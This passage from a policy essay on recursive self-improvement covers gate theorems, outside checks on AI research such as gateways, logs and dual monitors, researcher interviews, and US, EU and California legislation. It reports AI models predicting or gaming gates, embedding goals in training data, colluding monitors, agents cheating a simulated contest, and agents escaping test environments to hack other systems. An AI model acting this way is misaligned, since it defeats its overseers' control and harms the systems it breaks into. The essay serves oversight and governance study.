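The theorem of Moser and colleagues matters more, even though it is about the worst case. Similar results have been known in computer science since 1936, when Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Engineers still write programs that they can prove will stop, and use time limits for the rest. In the same way, a developer can restrict the kinds of change a system may propose. Self-improvement is unusual because the system proposing the changes may learn to predict the gate. A record of past acceptances and rejections may be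 enough for this, without running the gate's code. The self-referring candidate is an extreme version of a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

Scrivens's result depends on how much good and harmful changes are assumed to overlap. He cites measurements from three physical control systems in which the two were less than 0.1 standard deviations apart. At that distance, a gate that passes 1% of harmful changes passes only about 1.3% of good ones. If better evidence separated the two by three standard deviations, the same gate would pass 75% of good changes. Nobody has measured this distance for the changes that AI companies make to their largest models, so the severity of the trade-off for those models can't be determined from the theorem. A developer also needs only a finite number of improvements, and Scrivens accepts that a classifier may be adequate for 100 changes or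 fewer.

An outside gate avoids some of these limits. It can get around Löb's theorem by using T together with the extra axiom that T is reliable. People do this informally whenever they accept the result of a proof checker, though they have to take the extra axiom on trust. An automatic outside gate is still vulnerable to the self-referring candidate, because that construction works against any program. But an outside gate is easier to hide and can have more computing power than the system it checks. The construction fails if proposals come from a system that gets no feedback from the gate and can't model it, but this is hard to arrange when the system is supposed to learn from its mistakes.

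Moser and colleagues note that their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person. The theorems therefore leave open whether human review would work. Human reviewers still face overlapping evidence, and their errors also accumulate, but they make far fewer decisions. Suppose a company committee reviews one successor a month for ten years, one proposal in ten is harmful, and the committee misses 1% of the harmful ones. The chance that it approves at least one harmful successor is about 11%. An automatic gate with the same error rate, in a loop that proposes 120 changes a day, would reach the same chance on the first day.

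## Outside checks on changes inside a company

When a company committee approves a new model, it also approves the thousands of smaller changes that went into it, including many that perhaps nobody has read. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Scribner cites an OpenAI employee who says the company has largely automated training experimental models, with people directing the experiments. An outside check would let someone who doesn't work for the company examine such changes and, in the stronger versions, refuse them.

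### One change from proposal to adoption

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how AI agents devised training methods in Anthropic's project on unwanted behaviour. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, looked at the scores and tried again. The best results beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Suppose Anthropic now wants to use one of these methods, which makes models less deceptive, to train its next Claude.

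The check starts with a written proposal describing what will change, what result would count against the change and how to undo it. In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) propose that the company's researchers sort the AI's expected actions by risk before it begins. Trying the method on a small model would be routine. Changing how the company trains or evaluates its next model would need a written case and human approval. An outsider should examine the sorting, because a company in a hurry can save time by calling more of its work routine.

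An outsider should also look at the training data, which an AI may have written. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that an agent with its own goals could embed them in the data. They want developers to fully understand their training processes, and not to let AI assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust the AI.

The company can limit the computing power and permissions the agent needs to run the experiment. If each attempt takes half an hour on one chip, a budget of 500 chip-hours allows 1,000 attempts, so a sudden request for 10,000 chip-hours would stand out. Ginns and colleagues propose that the agent work in an isolated environment and act only through a single gateway, which is ordinary software rather than an AI. The gateway permits only operations that people have approved in advance, and it can stop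 any of them immediately. An outsider could find an unauthorised training run by comparing the chips in use with the approved experiments, but this comparison would miss a harmful experiment that stayed within its budget.

The gateway, rather than the agent, also records what happened, and a copy goes outside the company. In one common design, software calculates a short code from each entry and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry therefore changes its code and all the later ones, so the record no longer matches the outside copy. The record is complete only if the agent has no way to act except through the gateway.

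Next, someone other than the agent has to judge the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested their best methods on an unseen benchmark, in long conversations and on larger models, but people in Anthropic's own research programme ran those tests. An outside evaluator would use a test that neither the agent nor the company had seen, and would also check for damage to other abilities. It would tell the company little more than whether the method had passed, because detailed results would make it easier to tailor the next attempt to the test. If the method failed, or the evaluator couldn't get enough evidence, the company would not go ahead with the change.

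A method that works on a small model may not improve a large one, as Anthropic found when it tried one of Claude's earlier methods in its production system. The evaluator therefore also has to test the finished successor, and a person then decides whether to approve it. In 2024 an international group of scientists called for a rule that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, but Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear. The person deciding needs at least independent evidence, time to read it, and a job that doesn't depend on approving the successor.

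A company may need to reverse a change even if the decision to adopt it was a good one. If it has kept the old weights, it can switch back to the old model in minutes, but the code, data and research that the new model produced will remain. If the company found a fault in the new model after training two further generations on that data, it would have to discard both and lose months of work, so it would be tempted to patch the fault instead. An outsider could ask the company to rehearse the reversal before adopting the change and to keep a list of everything the new model produces or alters.

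At present the company controls all these stages. It does sometimes pause training, but it also decides when to resume. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models twice between July and late September 2026.

### What would trigger a check, and who could refuse

Clymer and colleagues, who work at Chinese and Western institutions, wrote their recommendations after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. A developer reaches the first of their two thresholds when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, the developer should understand how its models are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power.

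A developer crosses that threshold once AI makes its researchers more than twice as productive. If AI makes them *L* times as productive, losing the AI leaves 1/*L* of their output, while losing half of an equally able staff leaves about half. Kwa's central estimate of *L* for Anthropic was 2.5 in July 2026, and Cotra's later one was about 10, so Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold.

The other threshold concerns AI that could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, meaning the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. It might do so within a year, for example, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing used to train the leading models. By that point, a developer should be promptly telling its government about new dangers, including those from models it uses only internally, and should be able to stop spies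 and the AI itself from stealing its software. Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". The researchers don't give any outsider a veto, though they suggest that governments might need new powers to intervene quickly.

The Chinese newspaper Economic Observer published a stricter proposal in July 2026, which Huxiu carries. It criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for starting from a model's abilities instead of breaking up the loop. Its five grades depend on how much of the research the AI does:

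1. Ordinary help with research needs no extra limits.
2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal has to run in isolation, with logs.
3. An AI that forms its own hypotheses and changes its own structure gets limited resources and permissions, and outsiders must test it.
4. An AI that does most of the research needs a special licence and continuous auditing.
5. Full RSI is in principle off limits without supervision, and every experiment needs the highest level of security and a joint international assessment.

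The method for reducing deception would probably be in grade 3, because the agents proposed their own ideas. A company whose AI did most of its research would be in grade 4.

The grades come with four gates. One limits the AI's authority to modify itself and do original research, and another limits its access to key resources. The evaluation gate separates the stages of the work so that no single system can propose, make and judge a change. The deployment gate requires people to approve every major change. The newspaper also calls for tamper-proof logs, prompt reports of anomalies, real access to models for outside bodies, named people who are responsible, and liability insurance that matches the grade. Insurance might act as a further gate, because an insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the company and can refuse to cover it.

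Ginns and colleagues propose checking every action rather than waiting for a threshold. A monitoring model from the company's own supplier examines each action before it happens. A second monitor, from a different AI company, must approve every non-routine action and checks samples of the routine ones. This second monitor reports to an independent panel, which can bypass the company's board and go to a government body. Any monitor can freeze the work immediately, but only a person on the outside panel can allow it to resume. A person must always approve the creation of a successor.

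The designers tested this scheme on paper against five hypothetical incidents, each based on something AI had done in real experiments. It would have stopped three of them before they took effect. The exercise is useful, but the designers chose the incidents and judged the outcomes themselves, so it is only weak evidence of how often the scheme would work in a real company.

The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, notes that there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The institute plans to work out thresholds and escalation procedures with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish routine development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.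 Configuration matters because a model that is harmless when it is only allowed to read code can be much riskier when it is also allowed to launch training runs and edit the tests.

Chan and colleagues propose measurements instead of gates. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets, and list 14 metrics related to the gap or to the extent of automation. One is a list of actions that AI is allowed to take without human approval. Others track how much AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, how often AI tries to subvert the research, and how many defects turn up in work that has already passed review. If AI's part in major decisions and the number of defects both rise, the company has a reason to worry that it would not have if only one had risen.

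| Proposal | What triggers the check | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Nothing automatic; the thresholds are deadlines for preparation | The developer; perhaps a government with new powers |
| Economic Observer | The AI's share of the research, in five grades | The licensing body from grade 4; people at deployment |
| Ginns and colleagues | Every action, with stricter checks for those that are hard to reverse | Either monitor; only the outside panel can lift a freeze |
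| Institute for Security and Technology | Thresholds that it hopes to agree with developers and governments | Not settled |
| Chan and colleagues | Regular measurement | Nobody; the figures inform those who can |

A licence covers a whole class of work, so the licensing body could refuse to grant one before the AI had proposed anything, but it might not notice a dangerous change made under a valid licence. Ginns and colleagues' scheme could block an individual change, but it needs far more access to the company.

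### What AI researchers expect

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and three American universities. Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen expressed doubt at some point that improvements would feed on themselves, so at least 11 of those 20 must have expressed this doubt. Seventeen feared that institutions would fall behind, and 18 said that recursive self-improvement would make other dangers worse.

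The interviewees disagreed about how far off it is. Of the 21 who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI matched human researchers. The most common reason for doubt was that general intelligence might need a breakthrough, perhaps in memory, creativity or taste. University researchers were more sceptical than those at the companies. Interviewees suggested this was because believers choose to work at the companies, people there have seen progress at first hand, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate.

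Only 4 of the 20 Field interviewees who discussed the matter expected companies to sell models that could do AI research. Most expected companies to keep such models largely to themselves, so a test before public release would not cover them. Interviewees also described a stage at which results improve when people stop overseeing the work. Until then, human approval may catch enough errors to justify the delay. After that, it would slow the company down and make its results worse. The pessimists among them expected companies to drop it at that point, which would make voluntary approval least dependable when the AI is most capable.

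The researchers were split on red lines. A precise threshold is easy to enforce but may not suit a poorly understood risk, while a vague one is open to dispute. All of them agreed that the government and the public need to see more of what happens inside the companies, and that the government needs more capacity to forecast AI progress and build safeguards. With only 25 interviews, the percentages are weak evidence. But the researchers agreed on visibility even though they disagreed about RSI itself, which suggests that records and metrics will be easier to introduce than a veto.

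### Dependence on the company

An outside evaluator sees only what the company lets it see. Salvaggio stresses that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment and then removed the most useful evidence from it. Evaluators have tried to agree on common terms so that they don't have to bargain alone. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the research organisation Transluce founded and chairs, issued a standard for independent evaluations in December 2025. In September 2026, the forum published an open letter calling on all frontier AI companies to embed independent evaluators. More than 200 people signed it, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

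Evaluators would depend less on goodwill if the information left the company automatically, which is the purpose of the outside copy in Ginns and colleagues' scheme. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments on sensitive figures, such as how a company divides its computing power, with the figures perhaps published only as industry totals. But totals protect secrets poorly when there are few companies. With three companies, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two. Field suggests that the American government hold regular, anonymous interviews with company researchers, which would give it a source that management doesn't control.

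Access is hardest to arrange for the second monitor, because a company would have to let a competitor's model read its most valuable training methods. The company might agree if the model ran on the company's own machines and could send messages only to the panel. No technical arrangement can make a company take part, and Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme assumes one that is willing or legally obliged to do so.

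### Review that falls behind

According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, wrote to the prime minister about this in November 2026. The letter says that about 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and that each OpenAI researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work per working day. A researcher who spent the whole working day reviewing that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

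Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind put a hundred agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a fix. The contest collapsed within about half an hour, before people read the complaints.

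The usual remedy is to let machines handle routine work and save people for the rest. How well this works depends on how much is left for people. Suppose each of the 30,000 agents takes one action a minute, or 43 million a day, and a person needs ten minutes to review one. If one action in 1,000 needs human review, the company needs 900 full-time reviewers. If one in 100,000 does, it needs nine. This gives the company a strong incentive to widen the definition of routine, so an outsider who wants to know whether review is real should start with that definition.

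Automatic freezes help with the speed of AI research, because they can pause the work until a reviewer catches up. In the DeepMind experiment, halting the contest after any credible complaint would probably have ended the cheating early, but it would also have let one mistaken or malicious agent stop everyone's work. Agents are also easier to monitor than human staff. Chan and colleagues note that agents leave far more detailed logs, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with people.

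### Small changes that add up

Whenever a company reviews changes one at a time, its errors accumulate, but harm can also accumulate when it applies its own rule correctly every time. Suppose a company accepts any change that lowers a model's score on an honesty test by no more than half a point. Twenty changes that each lower the score by 0.4 points would all pass, and together they would reduce it from 95 to 87.

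The company can prevent this by comparing each new version with a fixed earlier one as well as with its immediate predecessor. If the total loss may not exceed 2 points, the sixth of those changes fails. The total loss is also easier to detect, because the number of test questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Detecting a loss of 2 points takes about one twenty-fifth as many questions as detecting a loss of 0.4.

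Combinations of changes are harder to check than single changes. One change might let agents remember earlier sessions, and another might let them start training runs. Each could be safe alone, but an agent with both could carry on a project that nobody had approved. Nobody can test every combination, since a hundred changes form 4,950 pairs and far more larger groups. Human approval of each generation would allow testing of the complete successor, which covers the combination the company will actually use.

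If only a new generation of models requires approval, a company can make other important changes without it. The Institute for Security and Technology expects RSI to develop gradually, through tools and the coordination of agents as well as through the models. A company could change its tools and the way its agents coordinate while still using a model it approved months ago. The list of permissions that Chan and colleagues propose would help to catch such changes if a large enough change to the list also required approval.

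### Reviewers with the same faults

Ginns and colleagues point out that only a model of similar ability could check everything a research model does, but such a model may share the research model's blind spots or collude with it. They therefore want a second monitor from another company, though even that one may make some of the same mistakes.

An outsider can measure how often both monitors miss the same fault by planting faults. Chan and colleagues propose a test of this kind, in which an AI is told to sabotage experiments in a safe copy of the company's systems and the evaluator counts how often the monitors notice. Suppose the AI plants 200 faults. The company's monitor misses 20 and the other company's misses 30. If their errors were independent, about three faults would escape both. If 15 escape both, the second monitor has caught only five of the 20 that the first one missed, and the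 company needs a different kind of check. The test covers only sabotage that somebody thought to request, and the copy may not be realistic enough.

What an AI reviewer can examine may matter as much as who made the reviewer. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that an AI reviewer of AI-written research papers could not be trusted on its own, and that reviewers with access to the material behind the papers identified three kinds of failure. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a much larger experiment, in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so many reviewers closely resembled the agents whose work they reviewed. They still checked that work reliably when they ran the code.

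Running the code gives reviewers evidence that doesn't depend on their opinions, which is probably how such similar models could check each other. Rerunning code works less well for the deception example. A reviewer can repeat the training and confirm the scores, but if the benchmark misses some kind of deception, so will every reviewer who reruns it.

### Clune's case for building it anyway

Jeff Clune, an AI researcher who co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence, accepts that self-improving AI is dangerous but works on it anyway. He gives three reasons in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. First, superintelligence could cure diseases and end much poverty, and he expects the benefits to outweigh the harm. Second, he thinks somebody will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among the builders. Third, the same methods can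 make AI safer, because they can search automatically for a model's surprising abilities and failures and then help patch them.

The argument that someone will build the technology anyway is weaker than it looks, because every developer can make it and each one that acts on it puts more pressure on the others. It also isn't a reason to refuse outside checks, since a careful developer can accept an outside veto. The expected benefits are a reason to build the technology at some point, but they don't determine how fast to build it.

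Some evidence supports the safety argument. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents found better remedies than experienced people did, and giving the agents those people's ideas at the start didn't improve the results. Automated search can also try far more attacks on a model than a human team could, which would help with the shortage of reviewers. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents worked on failures that already had public benchmarks. The researchers chose these failures partly because they could use a benchmark to judge whether a remedy worked, instead of relying on a fallible person. They cite research warning that automated safety work is more dangerous where no such test exists, because people may not notice the AI's mistakes.

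A tool that finds failures also doesn't have to improve itself. Clune could answer that a fixed tool will fall behind the models it tests, and the way benchmarks become less useful as models improve supports this. A self-improving tester might keep up, but if the same loop finds faults, patches them and checks the patches, it can come to select patches that only hide faults from its own search. An outside evaluator could run a self-improving tester on a company's models and withhold some of the failures it finds, to see whether the company's patches fix those too.

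## Laws and bills that would require outside checks

A company can end a voluntary outside check by withdrawing its consent, so some legislators want to make checks compulsory. A law can prohibit a company from letting AI improve its successor until safeguards exist, permit the work only after an outsider has checked it, or allow the work but require the company to disclose what it is doing.

A company can put a model to work on the training code for the next one as soon as the model is trained, which may be months before any customer uses it. A law could prohibit this work, require permission first, or allow it and require a report afterward. None of these rules would affect the work if the law applied only when a company released a product.

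### Bans until safeguards exist

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has proposed a federal ban called the Human Control Over AI Act. According to CNBC's account of Khanna's summary, relayed in Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the bill would outlaw AI models that "recursively self-improve", or that alter their main goals, their confinement or their off switch, "on their own". The ban would lift only once the government had put safeguards in place and an agency had given its approval, both of which would be required.

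A new agency would license training as well as deployment, so the law would cover work inside the lab. Independent auditors would work in every frontier lab and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment would face criminal penalties, and so would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. If "deployed" means released to customers, an engineer who ran an unlicensed self-improving system inside the company would violate the ban without committing the crime of deploying it.

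Khanna had not yet introduced the bill when Common Dreams published *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) on 29 September. Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the proposal will probably have to start over in the next one.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a broader bill on 3 September, with Representative Greg Casar as a sponsor. MeriTalk reported that it would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until Congress set federal safety rules. In California, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026).

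### Red lines and statements

Scientists had proposed a similar rule two years earlier. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on a set of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to a model that trains its successor as well as one that edits itself.

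That makes it an unusual permission rule, because a person has to help as well as approve. But it doesn't specify how much help is required, so an engineer who read a one-page summary and started the training run would arguably have done both.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in 2025, asked governments to agree on international limits. The deadline was the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. In December 2026, Ginns and colleagues wrote that no agreement to halt self-improvement was in sight.

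The demands became more specific in September 2026. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, urged countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until researchers had done the work needed to make it safe. On 24 September, during the General Assembly, the Future of Life Institute welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. On 28 September, a group of heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.

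Brakel (2026) writes in *We must pressure AI companies* that the leaders recognised that companies alone cannot manage the risks of AI, and called for an international institution to govern it. Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, considered this an excellent first step but also wanted Türk's limits on self-improvement and binding independent oversight. Brakel opposed any deal in which governments shielded companies from liability.

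None of these statements binds a company. Türk's condition also does not specify who would decide that the safety research was finished, while Khanna's bill at least gives that decision to an agency.

### What existing American rules reach

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law, but it also covers unreleased models. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. A company can therefore start work on recursive self-improvement without asking anyone, and the state learns about it later, only as far as the company's own assessment describes it.

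One supporter quoted by the California State Senate expected the state's AI safety law to help "surface signs of threats in a timely manner", but its first year was disappointing. According to the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any incident that year met the threshold for a report, including the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them.

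New York modelled the final text of its RAISE Act on California's law. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but nobody has to approve their day-to-day work. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

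Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. An auditor can look at internal work that a product test would miss, but a company may train several generations of models between audits.

The federal testing framework is voluntary and covers only models headed for release, not those a company keeps for its own research. A June 2026 executive order called for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) therefore describes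 the result as licensing in practice. Officials still can't easily object to an internal model if they don't know it exists.

A bipartisan bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would give the government that missing information but no power to refuse approval. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, federal evaluators who test a company's models could request its internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review and the methods behind those estimates. Every federal test before deployment would also measure whether the model could do AI research by itself.

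Company directors may already have a duty to watch for these risks. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that directors of companies using RSI can be liable under Delaware's duty of oversight if they ignore serious risks. That duty applies before any product release, but shareholders usually enforce it after the harm has occurred.

### The dispute over Europe's research exemption

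The EU's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate those models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service.

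On a plain reading, this exempts Tuesday's work, because both the new model and its successor are still in development. The question became urgent after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says the Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing.

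One textual argument against applying the exemption is that it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers has plainly reached the real world. But the Act defines such testing as something a developer does to gather data about a system's intended use, which doesn't obviously describe an accidental escape.

The other argument comes from a recital, an explanatory passage that guides courts but does not bind them. The recital exempts a company from duties for a model it uses purely internally, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A model that builds the company's next commercial model is arguably essential to a product. This is a better argument for covering RSI, though the plain words of Article 2(8) count against it.

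If the lawyers are right, a company that used a model already on sale to train the next one would still have duties for the older model, while a company that used a stronger, unreleased model might, perversely, have none. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, which could settle part of the question.

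### California's attempt to reach internal use

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that directly address the internal use of AI models. One of them, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), would revise SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB* that the bill treats RSI as a catastrophic risk. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, and report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would also assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research.

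AB 1 is not quite a licensing law, because the company would still do its own assessment and could go ahead once that was done, with an evaluator on site. The bill's strength is that the state's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate the pace of AI research. Companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing among research, safety and customers, and independent evaluators would check the figures. The same state office could cap the computing that goes to frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports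 that the office would review the cap and the delay every quarter. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

A cap on the share of computing used for research has a weakness, because the amount allowed grows as a company buys chips. Under a 40% cap, a company with 100,000 chips may use 40,000 for research, and once it has 200,000 chips, it may use 80,000. The quarterly review could correct for this, but only if officials lowered the percentage as fast as the company bought chips. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous writer on AI who likes AB 1, has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of a related worry about using fractional caps as the measure.

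| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What happens on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna's bill | Announced in September | The company may not start until federal rules exist and an agency approves |
| McNerney's moratorium | Introduced in California | The company may not start during the pause |
| AB 1 | Introduced in California | The company assesses the risk first; the state can order a stop |
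| SB 27 | Introduced in California | The state can delay the work or limit its computing |
| SB 53 | In force | The work goes ahead; summaries of risk assessments follow |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | The work goes ahead under the company's published framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | The work goes ahead; an auditor visits once a year |
| EU AI Act | In force | Lawyers disagree |
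| Federal testing framework | Voluntary | Nothing, unless the company plans a release |

### Two cases that test a definition

A prohibition or a licence must define what it covers, and two cases can test the definition. In the first, an engineer at an AI company asks a coding assistant to speed up part of the program that will train the next model. The assistant changes 40 lines, and the engineer reads them, runs the tests and merges the change. In the second, a thousand agents choose the experiments, train candidate models, judge the results and pick a winner, and a director signs a form at the end.

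Most people who want a law would want it to cover the automated team but not the engineer, a distinction that is surprisingly hard to write into law.

| Wording | The coding assistant | The automated team |
|---|---|---|
| AI that helps to improve a later AI | Covered | Covered |
| AI that modifies itself | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI that builds its successor with no human involvement | Not covered | Not covered, because the director signs |
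| A model able to do an AI researcher's job | Covered, if it runs on such a model | Covered |
| AI that changes the next model's training or tests before a person has reviewed the change | Not covered | Covered |

The first wording would outlaw ordinary work at any company where engineers use AI to write code. The second misses both cases because the successor is a new set of weights and the old model is unchanged. The third resembles the definition that Ginns and colleagues use, in which AI proposes, makes, evaluates and adopts changes "without human involvement". That definition works well in an essay, but a company could avoid a statute that used it by having one person sign off on the changes.

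Khanna's summary could have either problem, depending on what "on their own" modifies. If the phrase applies only to changes in a model's objectives and controls, "recursively self-improve" is unqualified and might cover the engineer. If it also applies to "recursively self-improve," the director's signature might exempt the automated team.

A law defined by a model's ability fails for a different reason. The assistant and the thousand agents may be copies of the same model, differing only in the software around them and the permissions the company has given them. Company thresholds based on ability have the same problem.

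The last wording separates the two cases because it concerns who reviews a decision. But a company could formally comply without careful review. An engineer who approved 400 changes in an eight-hour day, for example, would have 72 seconds for each. A legislature could require records of what the reviewer examined, or have an embedded evaluator check a sample. Real companies also fall between the two cases. In August 2026, Anthropic's AI was completing about a quarter of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, and it is unclear whether such supervision amounts to review.

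Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* is drafted much more loosely. It would extend a legal term to any AI process that "may possess" one or more "indicator properties of ambition". These include misalignment, hacking and "recursively self-improving AI", and almost any capable model may possess one of them.

Some proposals avoid the definition. The Office of Rep. Lieu describes an AI Kill Switch Act that would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their systems. This requirement would be the same whether a system was helping an engineer or running a laboratory, but it wouldn't specify when to shut the system down.

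A vague definition also tends to do less harm in a disclosure law than in a ban. If a reporting rule accidentally covers an engineer's work, the company has to file some unnecessary figures, whereas a criminal ban with the same flaw could expose the engineer to prosecution.

### The opponents' case

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects to the wording of the Sanders bill, arguing that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Casar, for example, has described today's models as too powerful to control properly. If the bill bans systems that people can't control, his description suggests that it would ban products already on sale.

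The usual reply is to let an agency work out the details. Khanna's agency would write safety rules, and a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 noted that the attorney general could update the definition of a "large developer" as technology changed. This helps the rules keep up with a field that changes every few months, but legislators then vote without knowing exactly what they are banning. That is harder to defend for a ban punishable by prison than for a reporting deadline.

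Opponents also point to lost benefits. A ban that covered the automated team would stop its safety work too, and AI agents have already found better ways to reduce deception in models than experienced researchers did. Supporters can answer that a temporary ban only postpones those gains, and that scientists and doctors could keep using existing models during it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster. That may be true of a kill switch, but it is a poor defence of SB 27, which Mowshowitz supports because it could seriously slow the growth of AI capabilities.

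The objection about rivals is harder to answer. Ginns and colleagues argue that a moratorium works only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction joins and others can verify that they comply. If Chinese developers are only months behind, an American ban that lasted longer could end the US lead without preventing RSI. To address this, Khanna's bill calls for the administration to seek enforceable agreements and use targeted export controls, but the ban, as summarised, would not depend on either succeeding.

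Within one country, though, the same objection is a reason to pass a law. In *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, White quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who says that companies neglect basic safety practices because none will risk falling behind. A rule that binds them all reduces that risk. The length of any delay a law causes also matters. Disclosure takes some staff time, and a two-week check delays a company by at most two weeks, while a ban with no fixed end could delay it for years.

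A state can't bind companies everywhere, and Congress may block California's rules. A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years, and Newsweek notes that it could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the draft from groups representing industry, civil society and labour. Thomas Woodside, whose Secure AI Project sponsors both AB 1 and SB 27, thinks full recursive self-improvement could possibly begin in 2027. If it does, three years without state rules would matter a great deal unless the federal law replacing them also covered models used only inside a company.

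## Verifying limits between rival companies and countries

No government can pass a law that binds every developer, and few developers want to stop while their rivals continue. A limit on recursive self-improvement that covered all of them would require an agreement, and each party would want proof that the others were keeping it.

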